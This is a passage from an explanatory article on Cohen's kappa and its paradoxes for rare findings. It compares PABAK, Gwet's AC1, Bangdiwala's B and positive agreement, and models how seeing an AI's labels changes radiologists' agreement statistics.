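The prevalence index runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when positive and negative labels are equally common overall. The bias index is the difference between the two raters' positive rates. "Bias" here means only that one rater says "positive" more often than the other, and either of them could be the more accurate. Xie, in *Agree or Disagree?*, gives the formula connecting the indices to kappa:

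kappa = (2 × observed agreement − 1 − prevalence index² + bias index²) / (1 − prevalence index² + bias index²)

For a given observed agreement short of 100%, kappa falls as the prevalence index moves away from zero, which is the first paradox, and rises as the bias index moves away from zero, which is the second. (If both indices are zero, the formula reduces to twice the observed agreement minus one. Byrt and colleagues proposed using that figure, PABAK, as an adjusted kappa.)

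The formula also shows that Gwet's two pairs of raters differ in prevalence as well as bias. Ignoring signs, the first pair have a prevalence index of 0.30 and a bias index of 0.10, while the second pair have a prevalence index of 0.10 and a bias index of 0.30. Kappa would be 0.20 if both indices were 0.10 or if both were 0.30. About half of the rise in kappa from 0.13 to 0.26 therefore comes from the second pair's more even split between positive and negative labels, which is an example of the first paradox.

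The name "prevalence index" is misleading because the index is calculated from how often the raters say "positive", not from how many images show the finding. For the same patients, the rheumatologists' index was 0.61 when they knew the order of the radiographs and −0.26 when they did not. For the two raters in the prevalence table, the index would be −0.78 at 1% prevalence, the same as for two perfect raters at about 11% prevalence.

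### An AI that calls more positives than the reader

AI systems usually produce a score, and whoever sets the threshold decides how many images the system calls positive. Suppose a reader calls 100 of 1,000 images positive, and a team tries an AI at three thresholds. In this invented example, the AI and the reader agree on 920 images at each threshold.

| AI threshold | AI's positives | Both positive | Only AI positive | Only reader positive | Both negative | Kappa |
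|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 20 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 900 | 0.31 |
| **Middle** | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 860 | 0.56 |
| **Low** | 180 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 820 | 0.67 |

The AI's kappa is highest at the low threshold, where it calls 80% more positives than the reader does, and lowest at the high threshold. Most of the difference comes from the prevalence index. As the threshold falls, the AI and the reader agree on more positives and fewer negatives, and chance agreement falls from 0.88 to 0.76. The second paradox explains little of the difference, because the bias index is 0.08 in size at both thresholds, with opposite signs, and adds less than 0.01 to kappa at the low one. When a finding is rare, an AI that calls too many positives can therefore get a much higher kappa than one that calls too few, even if both disagree with the reader equally often.

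Calling more images positive raises kappa only if the reader also called enough of the extra ones positive. If the AI moved from the middle threshold to the low one, and the reader had called all 80 of its extra positives negative, kappa would fall from 0.56 to 0.34.

A team that chose the threshold with the highest kappa here would get an AI that flags everything the reader flags, plus 80 other images. If the reader is right about those 80, nearly half of the AI's positives are false alarms, which could be a serious nuisance in a busy department. If the reader missed something on most of them, the AI is much better than the reader. Reporting both positive rates (18% for the AI and 10% for the reader) at least shows the discrepancy, and someone can then look at the 80 images. Calculating positive and negative agreement separately also helps show where the disagreements lie.

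### Is dependence on prevalence a defect?

Critics say that the dependence on prevalence makes kappa hard to interpret and prevents comparison between populations. Xie, who favours replacing kappa, cites a textbook warning that this dependence hampers comparisons between studies in which the prevalence of a disorder differs. In 2005 the statistician Werner Vach replied that the dependence does not matter. By Xie's account, Vach argued that kappa's whole purpose is to take account of how often raters say "positive", and that the effect of the true prevalence is negligible.

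Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, restate the first part of this defence with an example. If two raters each call half of the images positive, agreement on 80% shows that their labels are related. If each calls 90% positive, 80% is the lowest agreement possible, because they would disagree on only 20% even if they never called the same image negative. Kappa is 0.60 in the first case and −0.11 in the second. Vach and Gerke conclude that any reasonable measure has to depend on both the agreement rate and the prevalence.

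The prevalence table supports the critics' point about comparing kappas. The same two raters have a kappa of 0.64 on one set of images and 0.07 on another, so a difference in kappa between two hospitals is not evidence that one has better readers. Equal kappas aren't evidence of equal skill either. If sensitivity equals specificity, raters need 0.90 on both to reach a kappa of 0.64 when half the images show the finding, but about 0.975 when 5% do.

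Vach is also right that raw agreement isn't enough on its own. At 1% prevalence, a program that called every image negative would agree with one of the raters in the table on 89% of images, but that rater would agree with an equally skilled colleague on only 82%.

True prevalence has a negligible effect on kappa only over part of its range. For raters with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, kappa stays between 0.53 and 0.64 as prevalence goes from 20% to 80%, and many studies are too small to detect a difference of that size. The effect is large when prevalence is below 10%, as it is for most findings in screening.

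Both sides accept that a measure may depend on prevalence. Gwet says so explicitly, but objects to the direction of kappa's dependence. He argues that if raters have high sensitivity and specificity, a good measure should be high whether the finding is rare or common, as his own coefficient, AC1, is. The disagreement is about whether a measure should describe the raters or the labels they produce. Two raters with 90% sensitivity and specificity seem to deserve a good score at any prevalence. But if only 1% of 1,000 images show the finding, each rater would be expected to call 108 images positive and be right about only 9 of them, so a low score describes those labels fairly.

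De Vet and colleagues make a similar distinction using the example of weighing people. An error of half a kilogram matters little for adults, who range from about 50 kg to more than 100 kg. It matters much more for newborn babies, who range from about 1.5 kg to 5 kg, because it could easily put them in the wrong order. The scales are equally good in both cases, but they are worse at telling babies apart. Kappa likewise depends on how much the images differ, because in the formula derived above it is the share of the variation in labels that comes from real differences between the images. When nearly every image is normal, there is little real variation, and even a modest number of errors will outweigh it. If no image shows the finding, kappa is zero however careful the raters are, because the images have no real differences to detect.

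Thompson and Walter show why this can matter when researchers use error-prone labels to study whether a finding is associated with something else, such as smoking. Random labelling errors make the association look weaker than it is, especially when kappa is low. In the model used here, the correlation between the labels and smoking is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of kappa. With a kappa of 0.64, the researchers would see 80% of the true correlation, and with a kappa of 0.07, only about a quarter of it. Thompson and Walter concluded that kappa can sometimes indicate validity as well as reliability. This is a reason to favour a measure that falls when the finding is rare.

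But Thompson and Walter also warned that the two raters' errors may be related, which would make a high kappa much less reassuring. Suppose that, among images with the same true label, the raters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because both find the same images difficult. This closes 30% of the gap between kappa and 1. At 50% prevalence, kappa rises from 0.64 to 0.75. At 1%, it rises from 0.07 to 0.35, and about four-fifths of that 0.35 comes from shared errors. The raters are no more accurate, and their labels are no more useful for studying smoking. So for a rare finding, even a fairly respectable kappa may mostly reflect shared errors. An AI and a reader whose labels helped to train it could easily share errors this way.

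Even if two raters' errors are unrelated, a table of their labels is not enough to work out how accurate they are. At 10% prevalence, two raters who each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 will, on average, both call 90 of 1,000 images positive, both call 730 negative and disagree on 180. Two raters who each have a sensitivity of 0.66 and a specificity of 0.94 will produce the same average counts at 20% prevalence. Kappa is 0.39 in both cases, but each rater misses 10% of the findings in the first case and 34% in the second.

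### Comparing an enriched test set with routine images

Developers often test AI systems and readers on sets in which about half of the images show the finding, while a hospital might see it in 5% of examinations. Two readers, each with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, would have a kappa of 0.64 on the test set and 0.25 at the hospital. On the popular Landis and Koch scale, their agreement would drop from "substantial" to "fair" without any change in how well they read.

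*University at Buffalo's teaching page* on the effect of prevalence recommends balancing positives and negatives when researchers can choose their cases. A balanced set is an efficient way to test whether readers can tell the two apart, and it avoids the steep part of the curve. But the resulting kappa applies to a population in which half of the people have the finding. A team that has to vouch for routine labels would do better to follow Thompson and Walter's advice and measure reliability where the finding is about as common as it will be in use. If the team has only an enriched set, it can weight the images to match routine practice, as in the earlier hospital example.

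If the enriched set has a trustworthy reference standard, such as biopsy results, the team can also estimate the readers' sensitivity and specificity and put them into the formula with the routine prevalence. Small errors in these estimates can change the predicted kappa a lot, especially when the finding is rare. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a prevalence of 1%, raising specificity from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the predicted kappa from 0.27 to 0.42. At 50% prevalence, the same change raises it only from 0.78 to 0.80. In a test set with 100 normal images, that change in specificity is a single image, so a team that wants to predict kappa for a rare finding needs far more than 100 normal images. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens also warn, in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, that kappa becomes precarious when one category is much more common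 than the other, because its standard error is then typically large.

The formula also assumes that readers are as accurate on routine images as on the test set. Kappa on routine images will be lower than predicted if the test images were easier, and higher if they were harder.

Suppose a hospital uses an enriched test to predict a kappa of 0.25 on its routine images, then measures 0.40. If the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the readers may be more accurate than they were in the test, with a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.94. Or they may be no more accurate, but their errors may have a correlation of about 0.2. Checking a random sample of the images, including some that both readers called negative, against the reference standard would help the hospital find out which explanation is right.

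## Choosing between kappa and its alternatives

Statisticians who think kappa is unreasonably low for rare findings have proposed other coefficients, most of which give much higher values. In the first section's table of 1,000 images, the AI and the reader agreed that 70 were positive and 850 were negative. The AI alone called another 50 positive, and the reader alone called another 30 positive. Kappa was 0.59, but other statistics calculated from the same four counts go as high as 0.96.

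The table below also shows two invented comparisons. In the middle column, the AI and the reader keep their positive rates (12% and 10%), but their labels are unrelated. In the last column, each labels 40 images positive, with no overlap.

| | AI and reader | Same positive rates, unrelated labels | 40 positives each, none in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observed agreement** | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
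| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.59 | 0 | −0.04 |
| **PABAK** | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| **AC1** | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| **Bangdiwala's B** | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| **Positive agreement** | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0 |
| **Negative agreement** | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

PABAK, AC1 and B are at least as high in the last column as in the first, although the raters in the last column never agree on a positive.

### Positive and negative agreement

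Positive agreement is the share of all positive labels that the other rater matched. The AI and the reader together gave 120 + 100 = 220 positive labels, and 2 × 70 = 140 of those were for images that both called positive, so positive agreement is 140/220 = 0.64. Machine-learning researchers call the same formula the F1 score. Negative agreement is the equivalent for negative labels, here (2 × 850)/(880 + 900) = 0.96.

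Observed agreement is the average of positive and negative agreement, weighted by how often the raters use each label. Here 11% of labels are positive, with agreement of 0.64, and 89% are negative, with agreement of 0.96, so observed agreement is 0.11 × 0.64 + 0.89 × 0.96, or 0.92 after rounding. When a finding is rare, observed agreement therefore depends mostly on negative agreement.

Neither positive nor negative agreement is corrected for chance. This hardly matters for positive agreement on a rare finding, because raters whose labels were unrelated would seldom call the same image positive. It matters a lot for negative agreement, which would be 0.89 here even if the raters' labels were unrelated.

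### PABAK and Bangdiwala's B

PABAK uses kappa's formula but fixes chance agreement at one half. For the AI and the reader it is 2 × 0.92 − 1 = 0.84. This is the kappa they would have if their 920 agreements were split evenly between positive and negative, and their 80 disagreements evenly between images only the AI called positive and images only the reader did. Those even splits are hypothetical, and the two raters might not agree on 92% of a set of images that produced them.

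For two categories, PABAK contains no information that observed agreement lacks. Despite its name, it ignores prevalence rather than adjusting for it. With more categories, the equivalent coefficient sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, so adding a category that nobody uses can raise the score. Two raters who agree on 70% of images score 0.60 on a four-grade scale, but about 0.63 if the scale includes a fifth grade that neither of them uses.

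Bangdiwala's B comes from a chart with one rectangle for each label. The rectangle's sides are the numbers of images to which each rater gave that label, and inside it is a square whose side is the number to which both gave it. B is the total area of the squares divided by the total area of the rectangles, (70² + 850²)/(120 × 100 + 880 × 900) = 0.90. Squaring the counts makes the common label dominate even more than it does in observed agreement. The chart is more useful than the coefficient because it shows that the positive square fills only 41% of its rectangle, while the negative one fills 91%.

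### High PABAK, low positive agreement

PABAK can be much higher than positive agreement. In a study by Pehrson and colleagues, six clinicians labelled 100 chest X-rays for findings outside the lungs. Average PABAK was 0.86 for the two novices, 0.90 for the two intermediate readers and 0.91 for the two experienced ones. Across all six, negative agreement averaged 0.97, but positive agreement averaged only 0.25.

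For individual labels, the team used Randolph's kappa, which extends PABAK to several readers. Kappa was 0.91 for subcutaneous emphysema (air under the skin) and 0.92 for abnormal lymph nodes. But positive agreement was 0.81 for emphysema and zero for lymph nodes, which means that no two clinicians ever marked abnormal lymph nodes on the same X-ray. Eight labels had zero positive agreement, yet all had a kappa of at least 0.92. The lowest kappa, 0.62, was for correctly placed devices such as tubes, which had a relatively good positive agreement of 0.56.

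Some of these zeros mean little, because the clinicians hardly used the labels. For two of the rarest labels, the confidence interval for positive agreement runs from 0 to 0.79, but for lymph nodes the upper limit is only 0.24.

The clinicians also labelled the same images again at least three weeks later. Each clinician's two sets of labels had an average PABAK of 0.94 and an average positive agreement of 0.38. So on a typical label, a clinician who had marked a finding in one round was more likely than not to leave it unmarked in the other. The paper's conclusion that the labels are reliable holds for the negatives. But Pehrson and colleagues explain that they reported positive agreement because an AI can only learn to detect a finding from images labelled positive, and by that standard most of these labels aren't good enough.

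Averaging agreement over many labels can hide disagreement about a few of them. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) illustrates this with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. People may dispute which animal it shows, but they will all agree that it doesn't show a horse or a cow, so average agreement rises with every irrelevant animal on the list. Including dozens of rare findings in a labelling scheme for chest X-rays can raise average agreement in the same way.

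### Gwet's case for AC1

In 2008, Gwet, in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, set out the argument for AC1. One of his examples has two raters classifying 125 people. They both say "positive" for 118 and disagree about the other 7, so they agree on 94%, yet kappa is −0.02. Gwet thinks that these raters should get a high score and that the fault lies in kappa's chance term, which is 0.945. Taken literally, it would mean that practically all of their agreement was luck. His alternative has five steps:

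1. A rater either knows the correct label or guesses.
2. Raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing.
3. A guess is like tossing a coin, so raters agree on half of the images for which somebody guesses. Chance agreement is therefore half the share of such images.
4. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels are split. If raters guessed on every image, about half of their labels would be positive. If almost all the labels are the same, there can't have been much guessing. He uses 4P(1 − P), where P is the average of the two raters' positive rates. This is 1 when P is 50% and approaches 0 as P approaches 0% or 100%.
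5. Chance agreement is half of that, 2P(1 − P), and AC1 uses it in place of kappa's chance term.

For the AI and the reader, P is 0.11, so the estimated share of guessed images is 0.39 and chance agreement is 0.196. AC1 is therefore (0.92 − 0.196)/(1 − 0.196) = 0.90. For the 125 people, AC1 is 0.94.

The first two steps improve on a literal reading of kappa, since radiologists don't guess on every image. AC1 also tends to vary less from sample to sample. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which it was often more stable than several versions of kappa, so the researchers who ran them recommended it for small samples with rare findings.

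But the example of the 125 people is less persuasive than it looks, because a kappa near zero is reasonable there. The two raters never both said "negative" about the same person, so the data contain no evidence that they can recognise a negative.

The fourth step is only an approximation, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* (Westover, Westover and Westover, 2024) showed that it isn't needed. If raters who guess disagree half the time, there should be about twice as many guessed images as disagreements. The AI and the reader disagree on 80 images, which implies about 160 guesses rather than the 392 that Gwet's formula gives. Chance agreement is then 0.08, the same as the rate of disagreement, and the coefficient is 0.91.

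The corrected coefficient is close to AC1 here, but the gap grows when positive and negative labels are equally common. In that case, 90% agreement would give an AC1 of 0.80 and a corrected coefficient of 0.89. The corrected coefficient depends only on observed agreement, so correcting AC1 under its own assumptions turns it into another way of reporting raw agreement.

Even if Gwet's model is right, many of the images that both the AI and the reader called positive can be coincidences when the coefficient is high. If both guessed by tossing separate coins on the same 160 images, they would both call about 40 of them positive. About 40 of the 70 shared positives would then be coincidences, even though the coefficient is 0.91.

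PABAK assumes that raters guess by tossing a coin, which is hard to believe for a rare finding. A radiologist who can't decide whether a faint spot is a nodule may lean towards "negative" because nodules are rare, or towards "positive" because missing one is dangerous. In models where raters know some labels and guess the rest, such as Guggenmoos-Holzmann's, the results depend heavily on how the raters are assumed to guess. Suppose the AI and the reader know the labels of the same images and guess on the others. If they guess by tossing a coin, they know 84% of the labels, which is the value of PABAK. If they guess "positive" only as often as they use that label overall, they know about 59%, which is the value of kappa.

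### Vach and Gerke's reply

Vach and Gerke object that Gwet's chance term, 2P(1 − P), measures chance disagreement rather than chance agreement. It is the probability that two raters with the same positive rate, P, will disagree if their labels are unrelated. To calculate kappa, one compares observed agreement with the agreement expected of unrelated raters, which is 0.804 for the AI and the reader, but for AC1 one compares it with their expected disagreement, 0.196. Vach and Gerke find this counterintuitive and show that it has odd consequences.

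For a given observed agreement, AC1 rises as the finding gets rarer. Suppose two raters agree on 92% of images and have equal positive rates. If each calls half of the images positive, kappa and AC1 are both 0.84. If each calls 11% positive, kappa is 0.59 and AC1 is 0.90. If each calls 4% positive, they have no positives in common, and kappa is −0.04, but AC1 is 0.91.

AC1 can also be high when the raters' labels are unrelated. Two programs that each flagged 5% of images at random would have a kappa of about zero and an AC1 of about 0.90. In Vach and Gerke's earlier example, two raters each call 90% of cases positive and agree on 80% of cases, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

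Gwet also argued that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Vach and Gerke point out that he measured bias against a "true" value defined by his own guessing model, so AC1 was likely to be closest to that value.

In Gwet's defence, a high score seems fair when two careful readers label 1,000 normal X-rays. They would raise a few false alarms, probably on different images, so their labels would be unrelated and kappa would be about zero, even though nearly all of the labels would be right. But two programs flagging images at random could produce exactly the same counts, even if 100 of the X-rays showed a tumour. AC1 would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show that raters can recognise the finding. Kappa would be about zero in both cases, so it at least wouldn't give false reassurance.

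### Why kappa's verbal bands do not carry over

Landis and Koch devised their popular 1977 scale for kappa. On it, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". AC1 is always at least as high as kappa when the raters have equal positive rates, and it is usually lower only when their rates are very different. Applying the scale to AC1 moves the agreement between the AI and the reader from "moderate" to "almost perfect". Two raters with the same positive rates as the AI and the reader, but whose labels were unrelated, would have "substantial" agreement.

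Researchers often interpret AC1 using the thresholds for kappa. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) used the same scale for both coefficients in *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses co-written by Gwet. For one pair of raters and one diagnosis, agreement was "moderate" by kappa (0.57) and "substantial" by AC1 (0.75). Vach and Gerke say that many others followed this example. The practice has spread to imaging, where *Mechanical axis image quality of the EOS imaging system* states that the usual thresholds for kappa can serve as a guideline for AC1. Geijer and colleagues call this practice inappropriate. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth lines in milk teeth, notes that nobody has yet devised thresholds for AC1, and reports both kinds of coefficient instead.

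Using the same threshold for kappa and AC1 can set a very weak standard for AC1. In their study of white blood cell scans, Campagna and colleagues counted a value of 0.80 or more as excellent for both. Suppose that two readers assessed 59 scans, and one called 5 positive while the other called 4 different ones positive. Kappa would be −0.08, but AC1 would be 0.82. With so few positives, AC1 would count as excellent no matter how little the readers agreed on which scans were positive.

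### Similar agreement, very different kappas

A study of scientific reviewing shows what AC1 can hide. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge individual criticisms from human-written and AI-written peer reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. For 27 of the papers, two scientists independently judged whether each criticism was correct.

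| Reviews written by | Criticisms | Observed agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans** | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| **AI** | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |

Kim and colleagues use Landis and Koch's scale to describe both AC1 values as "almost perfect" and the kappas as "slight" and "moderate". The scientists seem to have rejected human and AI criticisms at similar rates, estimated from the published figures at about 10% for human criticisms and between 11% and 14% for AI ones. Although kappa is sensitive to prevalence, the gap between the kappas therefore probably isn't due to the scientists rejecting far fewer of the human criticisms.

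When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed about half the time if the criticism came from an AI, but only about a fifth of the time if it came from a human. The gap between the kappas therefore mostly reflects a real difference, which barely shows up in AC1. If two scientists had each rejected 10% of the human criticisms at random, their AC1 would have been about 0.78, only slightly below the 0.81 that Kim and colleagues found.

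A kappa near zero can be informative in the same way. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), expert reviewers checked an AI's answers for hallucinations, or made-up content. They gave the same verdict on 74% of answers, but Fleiss' kappa was negative, so the researchers relied on AC1 instead. The negative kappa suggests that the reviewers mostly disagreed about which answers contained hallucinations, but the estimate is imprecise because only 82 answers had more than one reviewer.

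Kappa is always zero when only one of two raters gives every item the same label, however often they agree. This happened with some sets of labels in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of how people discuss AI harms on social media. The paper calls kappa "heavily deflated" and treats AC1 and observed agreement as evidence of strong reliability. But such data can't show whether the annotator who never varied would have recognised an exception, and using a different coefficient doesn't fix this.

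### Choosing by purpose

The best choice depends on what the team will do with the labels.

| What the team wants to know | What to use |
|---|---|
| How often would another rater give an image the same label? | Observed agreement |
| If one rater marks a finding, how likely is another to mark it? | Positive agreement |
| Do the labels distinguish between images well enough to study what goes with the finding? | Kappa, at the prevalence where the team will use the labels |
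| Which labels need clearer definitions? | The number of disagreements on each label, and each rater's positive rate |

For a rare finding, positive agreement and kappa usually matter most. With two categories, PABAK adds no information beyond observed agreement. AC1 is worth reporting if a team needs to compare its results with earlier studies that used it, but only alongside kappa and positive agreement.

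Çetin and Danış (2026), in *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, make a good case for looking beyond kappa. Three emergency physicians reviewed the records of 117 patients with urinary catheters, using a checklist of valid reasons for having one. One physician ticked "neurogenic bladder", a loss of bladder control caused by nerve damage, for 44 patients. The senior physician ticked it for 6 and the third for none. Kappa for that item was −0.03, about the same as for items that almost nobody ticked, where there was little to disagree about. AC1 flagged it as one of the two items with the most serious disagreement, as a simple count of the disputed patients would have done.

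AC1 was much less helpful for the verdict the audit was meant to produce. The senior physician judged 10 catheters unnecessary, and another physician judged only 1 unnecessary, which was among those 10. They agreed on 92% of patients, with an AC1 of 0.92, a kappa of 0.17 and a positive agreement of 0.18. A hospital would have reported that 8.5% of catheters were unnecessary if it had relied on the senior physician, but 0.9% if it had relied on the other.

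The choice of coefficient can also change which version of an AI looks best. In the earlier example of an AI tried at three thresholds, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.67 as the threshold fell, but AC1 dropped from 0.91 to 0.89. A team could therefore defend either the high or the low threshold by choosing which coefficient to cite.

The same freedom can turn a fail into a pass. Suppose that a team promises "chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.80" without naming a coefficient. Kappa between the AI and the reader turns out to be 0.59, so the labels fail. The team then reads about kappa's problems with rare findings and switches to PABAK (0.84) or AC1 (0.90), and the same labels pass. A program that called all 1,000 images negative would also pass, with a PABAK of 0.80 and an AC1 of 0.89, although it would miss every positive image.

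The team's reason for switching may be sincere, since kappa is low for rare findings, but the team could have known that the finding was rare before anyone labelled an image. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting observed agreement, how common each label is and at least one alternative coefficient alongside it. A team that changes its mind after seeing the results should still report the coefficient it first chose, together with the four counts, so that readers can calculate the other statistics.

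## What happens to kappa when the reader sees the AI's label

Showing readers the AI's labels can also make a failing result pass, even if the team uses the coefficient it promised. In the running example of 1,000 images, the AI and the unassisted reader disagreed on 80 images and had a kappa of 0.59, well below the promised 0.80. Suppose the reader now sees the AI's labels and switches to the AI's label on 48 of those 80 images.

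| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| **Both positive** | 70 | 100 |
| **Only AI positive** | 50 | 20 |
| **Only reader positive** | 30 | 12 |
| **Both negative** | 850 | 868 |
| **Observed agreement** | 0.920 | 0.968 |
| **Chance agreement** | 0.804 | 0.795 |
| **Kappa** | 0.59 | 0.84 |

The reader accepted 30 positives that only the AI had called and withdrew 18 that the AI had not called. Agreement rose from "moderate" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale.

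Kappa is 0.84 whether the reader's changes made the labels better or worse. Suppose the AI and the reader were right wherever they first agreed. If the reader was also right about all 80 disputed images, the 48 changes are all new errors, and the reader now misses 18 of the 100 findings. If the AI was right about all 80, the reader has corrected 48 mistakes and now catches 100 of the 120 findings instead of 70.

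### The switch rate

The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the reader changes to the AI's label after seeing it. Here it is 48/80, or 60%.

A simplified model, made for this explanation rather than taken from a study, shows how the switch rate affects kappa. In it, the AI and the reader start with the same positive rate. The reader switches to the AI's label in a share s of the cases where they disagree, equally often in each direction, and keeps the original label when they agree. Both positive rates then stay the same, so chance agreement doesn't change.

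Kappa is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreements. Switching reduces the observed disagreements to a share 1 − s of what they were and leaves the expected ones alone, so it closes a share s of the gap between kappa and 1:

assisted kappa = kappa + s × (1 − kappa)

A kappa of 0.40 becomes 0.46 if the reader switches to the AI's label in 10% of disagreements, and 0.70 if they switch in half. For the running example, the formula gives 0.59 + 0.6 × 0.41 ≈ 0.84, which is correct to two decimal places even though the AI and the reader have slightly different positive rates.

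The formula is less accurate if readers switch mostly in one direction. With only 30 switches, the reader in the example would have a kappa of 0.77 if all of them were from negative to positive, and 0.71 if all were from positive to negative. The formula gives 0.74 for both. The switch rate is therefore worth reporting separately for findings the reader added and findings the reader withdrew, especially since the two kinds of mistake have different consequences for patients.

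If a study reports kappa with and without the AI but not the switch rate, the formula can be turned round to estimate it:

s = (assisted kappa − unassisted kappa) / (1 − unassisted kappa)

This gives the net reduction in disagreements, which can be much smaller than the true switch rate because readers' inconsistency in a crossover study also creates new disagreements. If the reader in the example made the same 48 switches but also moved away from the AI on 18 of the 920 images where they had agreed, 50 disagreements would remain and the estimate would be about 38% instead of 60%.

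The estimate also requires kappas between a reader and the AI, not between two readers, and papers don't always make clear which they report. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, had 17 radiologists in Singapore read 500 mammograms without an AI and then, after a month's break, with one. Kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.60 for junior residents, from 0.59 to 0.62 for senior residents and from 0.66 to 0.71 for consultants. These values imply net switch rates of 13%, 7% and 15% if they compare readers with the AI, but the formula does not apply if they compare readers with each other. The paper's methods describe kappa as a measure of agreement between readers, but the values appear in a passage about agreement with the AI.

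A team that records each reader's label before revealing the AI's can count how often readers switch labels after seeing it. The team should also report the number of disagreements, because the precision of the switch rate depends on it. With 80 disagreements and a switch rate of 60%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±11 percentage points.

### Agreement between two readers who see the same AI

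Seeing the AI's labels can change two readers' agreement statistics even if they work separately. Suppose that each reader copies the AI on a random share c of the images and otherwise gives the label they would have given unassisted. Suppose also that whether one reader copies the AI on an image is independent of whether the other does, and that the AI and both readers have the same positive rate.

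On a share c² of the images, both readers copy and so always agree. On 2c(1 − c) of them, one reader copies and the other doesn't, so they agree as often as the AI agrees with an unassisted reader. On the remaining (1 − c)², neither copies, and they agree as often as they would have without the AI. Chance agreement is the same throughout, so their kappa is a weighted average:

assisted reader–reader kappa = c² + 2c(1 − c) × AI–reader kappa + (1 − c)² × reader–reader kappa

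Both kappas on the right are unassisted. A reader who copies the AI's label on a random share c of images also has a switch rate of c, because copying only changes a label if the reader would otherwise have disagreed with the AI. The table shows the results when all the unassisted kappas are 0.40.

| Share of images on which each reader copies | AI–reader kappa | Reader–reader kappa |
|---|---|---|
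| **0** | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **0.2** | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| **0.5** | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| **0.8** | 0.88 | 0.78 |

As readers copy the AI's label more often, agreement between them rises slowly at first, because two readers seldom both copy it on the same image. Fleiss' kappa is calculated from pairs of readers, so it rises in the same way whether there are two readers or twenty.

Agreement between readers can stay the same even when they copy the AI's label on many images. Suppose two readers start with a kappa of 0.60 with each other but only 0.40 with the AI. If each copies the AI on a quarter of the images, their kappa with each other falls to 0.55, because a copied label often conflicts with the other reader's own label. If each copies on half, it returns to 0.60. A team that checked only the agreement between readers would see no change, although the AI–reader kappa would have risen from 0.40 to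 0.70.

Researchers who label language have known for decades that shared suggestions can raise agreement. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) cites a 1993 study in which annotators who corrected a program's grammatical tags agreed with each other more than annotators who started from scratch. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) compared people labelling ambiguous videos with and without AI suggestions. On a chance-corrected measure, agreement between annotators was 0.67 with suggestions and 0.62 without, but agreement with the consensus was almost the same (0.64 and 0.63). The consensus included each annotator's own labels, so it was not an independent check on whether the suggestions had swayed them.

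### How accuracy can fall while agreement rises

With only two labels, either the AI or the reader is right whenever they disagree. Switching to the AI's label therefore either corrects an error or creates one, so it improves accuracy only if the AI is right in more than half of the cases where the reader switches.

Suppose that half of 1,000 images show a finding. Readers are 85% accurate on both positive and negative images, the AI is 80% accurate, and their errors are unrelated. The AI and a reader will disagree on about 290 images, with the reader correct on about 170 and the AI on about 120. If each reader copies the AI's label on an independently chosen random half of the images, each will correct about 60 errors and make about 85 new ones. Reader accuracy falls from 85% to 82.5%, but the AI–reader kappa rises from 0.42 to 0.71 and the reader–reader kappa from 0.49 to 0.58.

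The table compares this with two other cases in which readers copy on half of the images.

| | Readers 85% accurate, AI 80% | Readers 85% accurate, AI 90% | Readers 80% accurate, AI 85%, readers share some errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI–reader kappa** | 0.42 → 0.71 | 0.56 → 0.78 | 0.42 → 0.71 |
| **Reader–reader kappa** | 0.49 → 0.58 | 0.49 → 0.65 | 0.49 → 0.58 |
| **Readers' accuracy** | 85% → 82.5% | 85% → 87.5% | 80% → 82.5% |

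In the middle column, where the AI is better, accuracy and agreement both rise. In the last column, the two readers' errors have a correlation of about 0.2, perhaps because both find the same images difficult. The kappas in that column are the same as in the first, both before and after the readers see the AI's labels, but accuracy rises in the last column and falls in the first. Nobody could tell from these kappas alone whether accuracy had risen or fallen.

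Real readers don't copy the AI's labels at random, and a reader who judges well when to switch can become more accurate even with an AI that is less accurate than they are. In the first case, the reader makes 145 switches. If 100 of them corrected errors and 45 introduced new ones, the reader's accuracy would rise to 90.5%, and the AI–reader kappa would still be about 0.71.

Both outcomes are plausible. In the Singapore study, the AI was at least as good as the consultants at telling cancers from other cases, and accuracy rose by 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points across the three groups of readers, although the increase for consultants could easily have been chance. Practice may also have helped, because all of the readers did the unassisted session first. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, by contrast, most of the radiologists disagreed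 with the AI 86 times and were right 76 times. Switching to the AI's answer would usually have been a mistake in those cases, though a single reader is less likely to be right than a majority.

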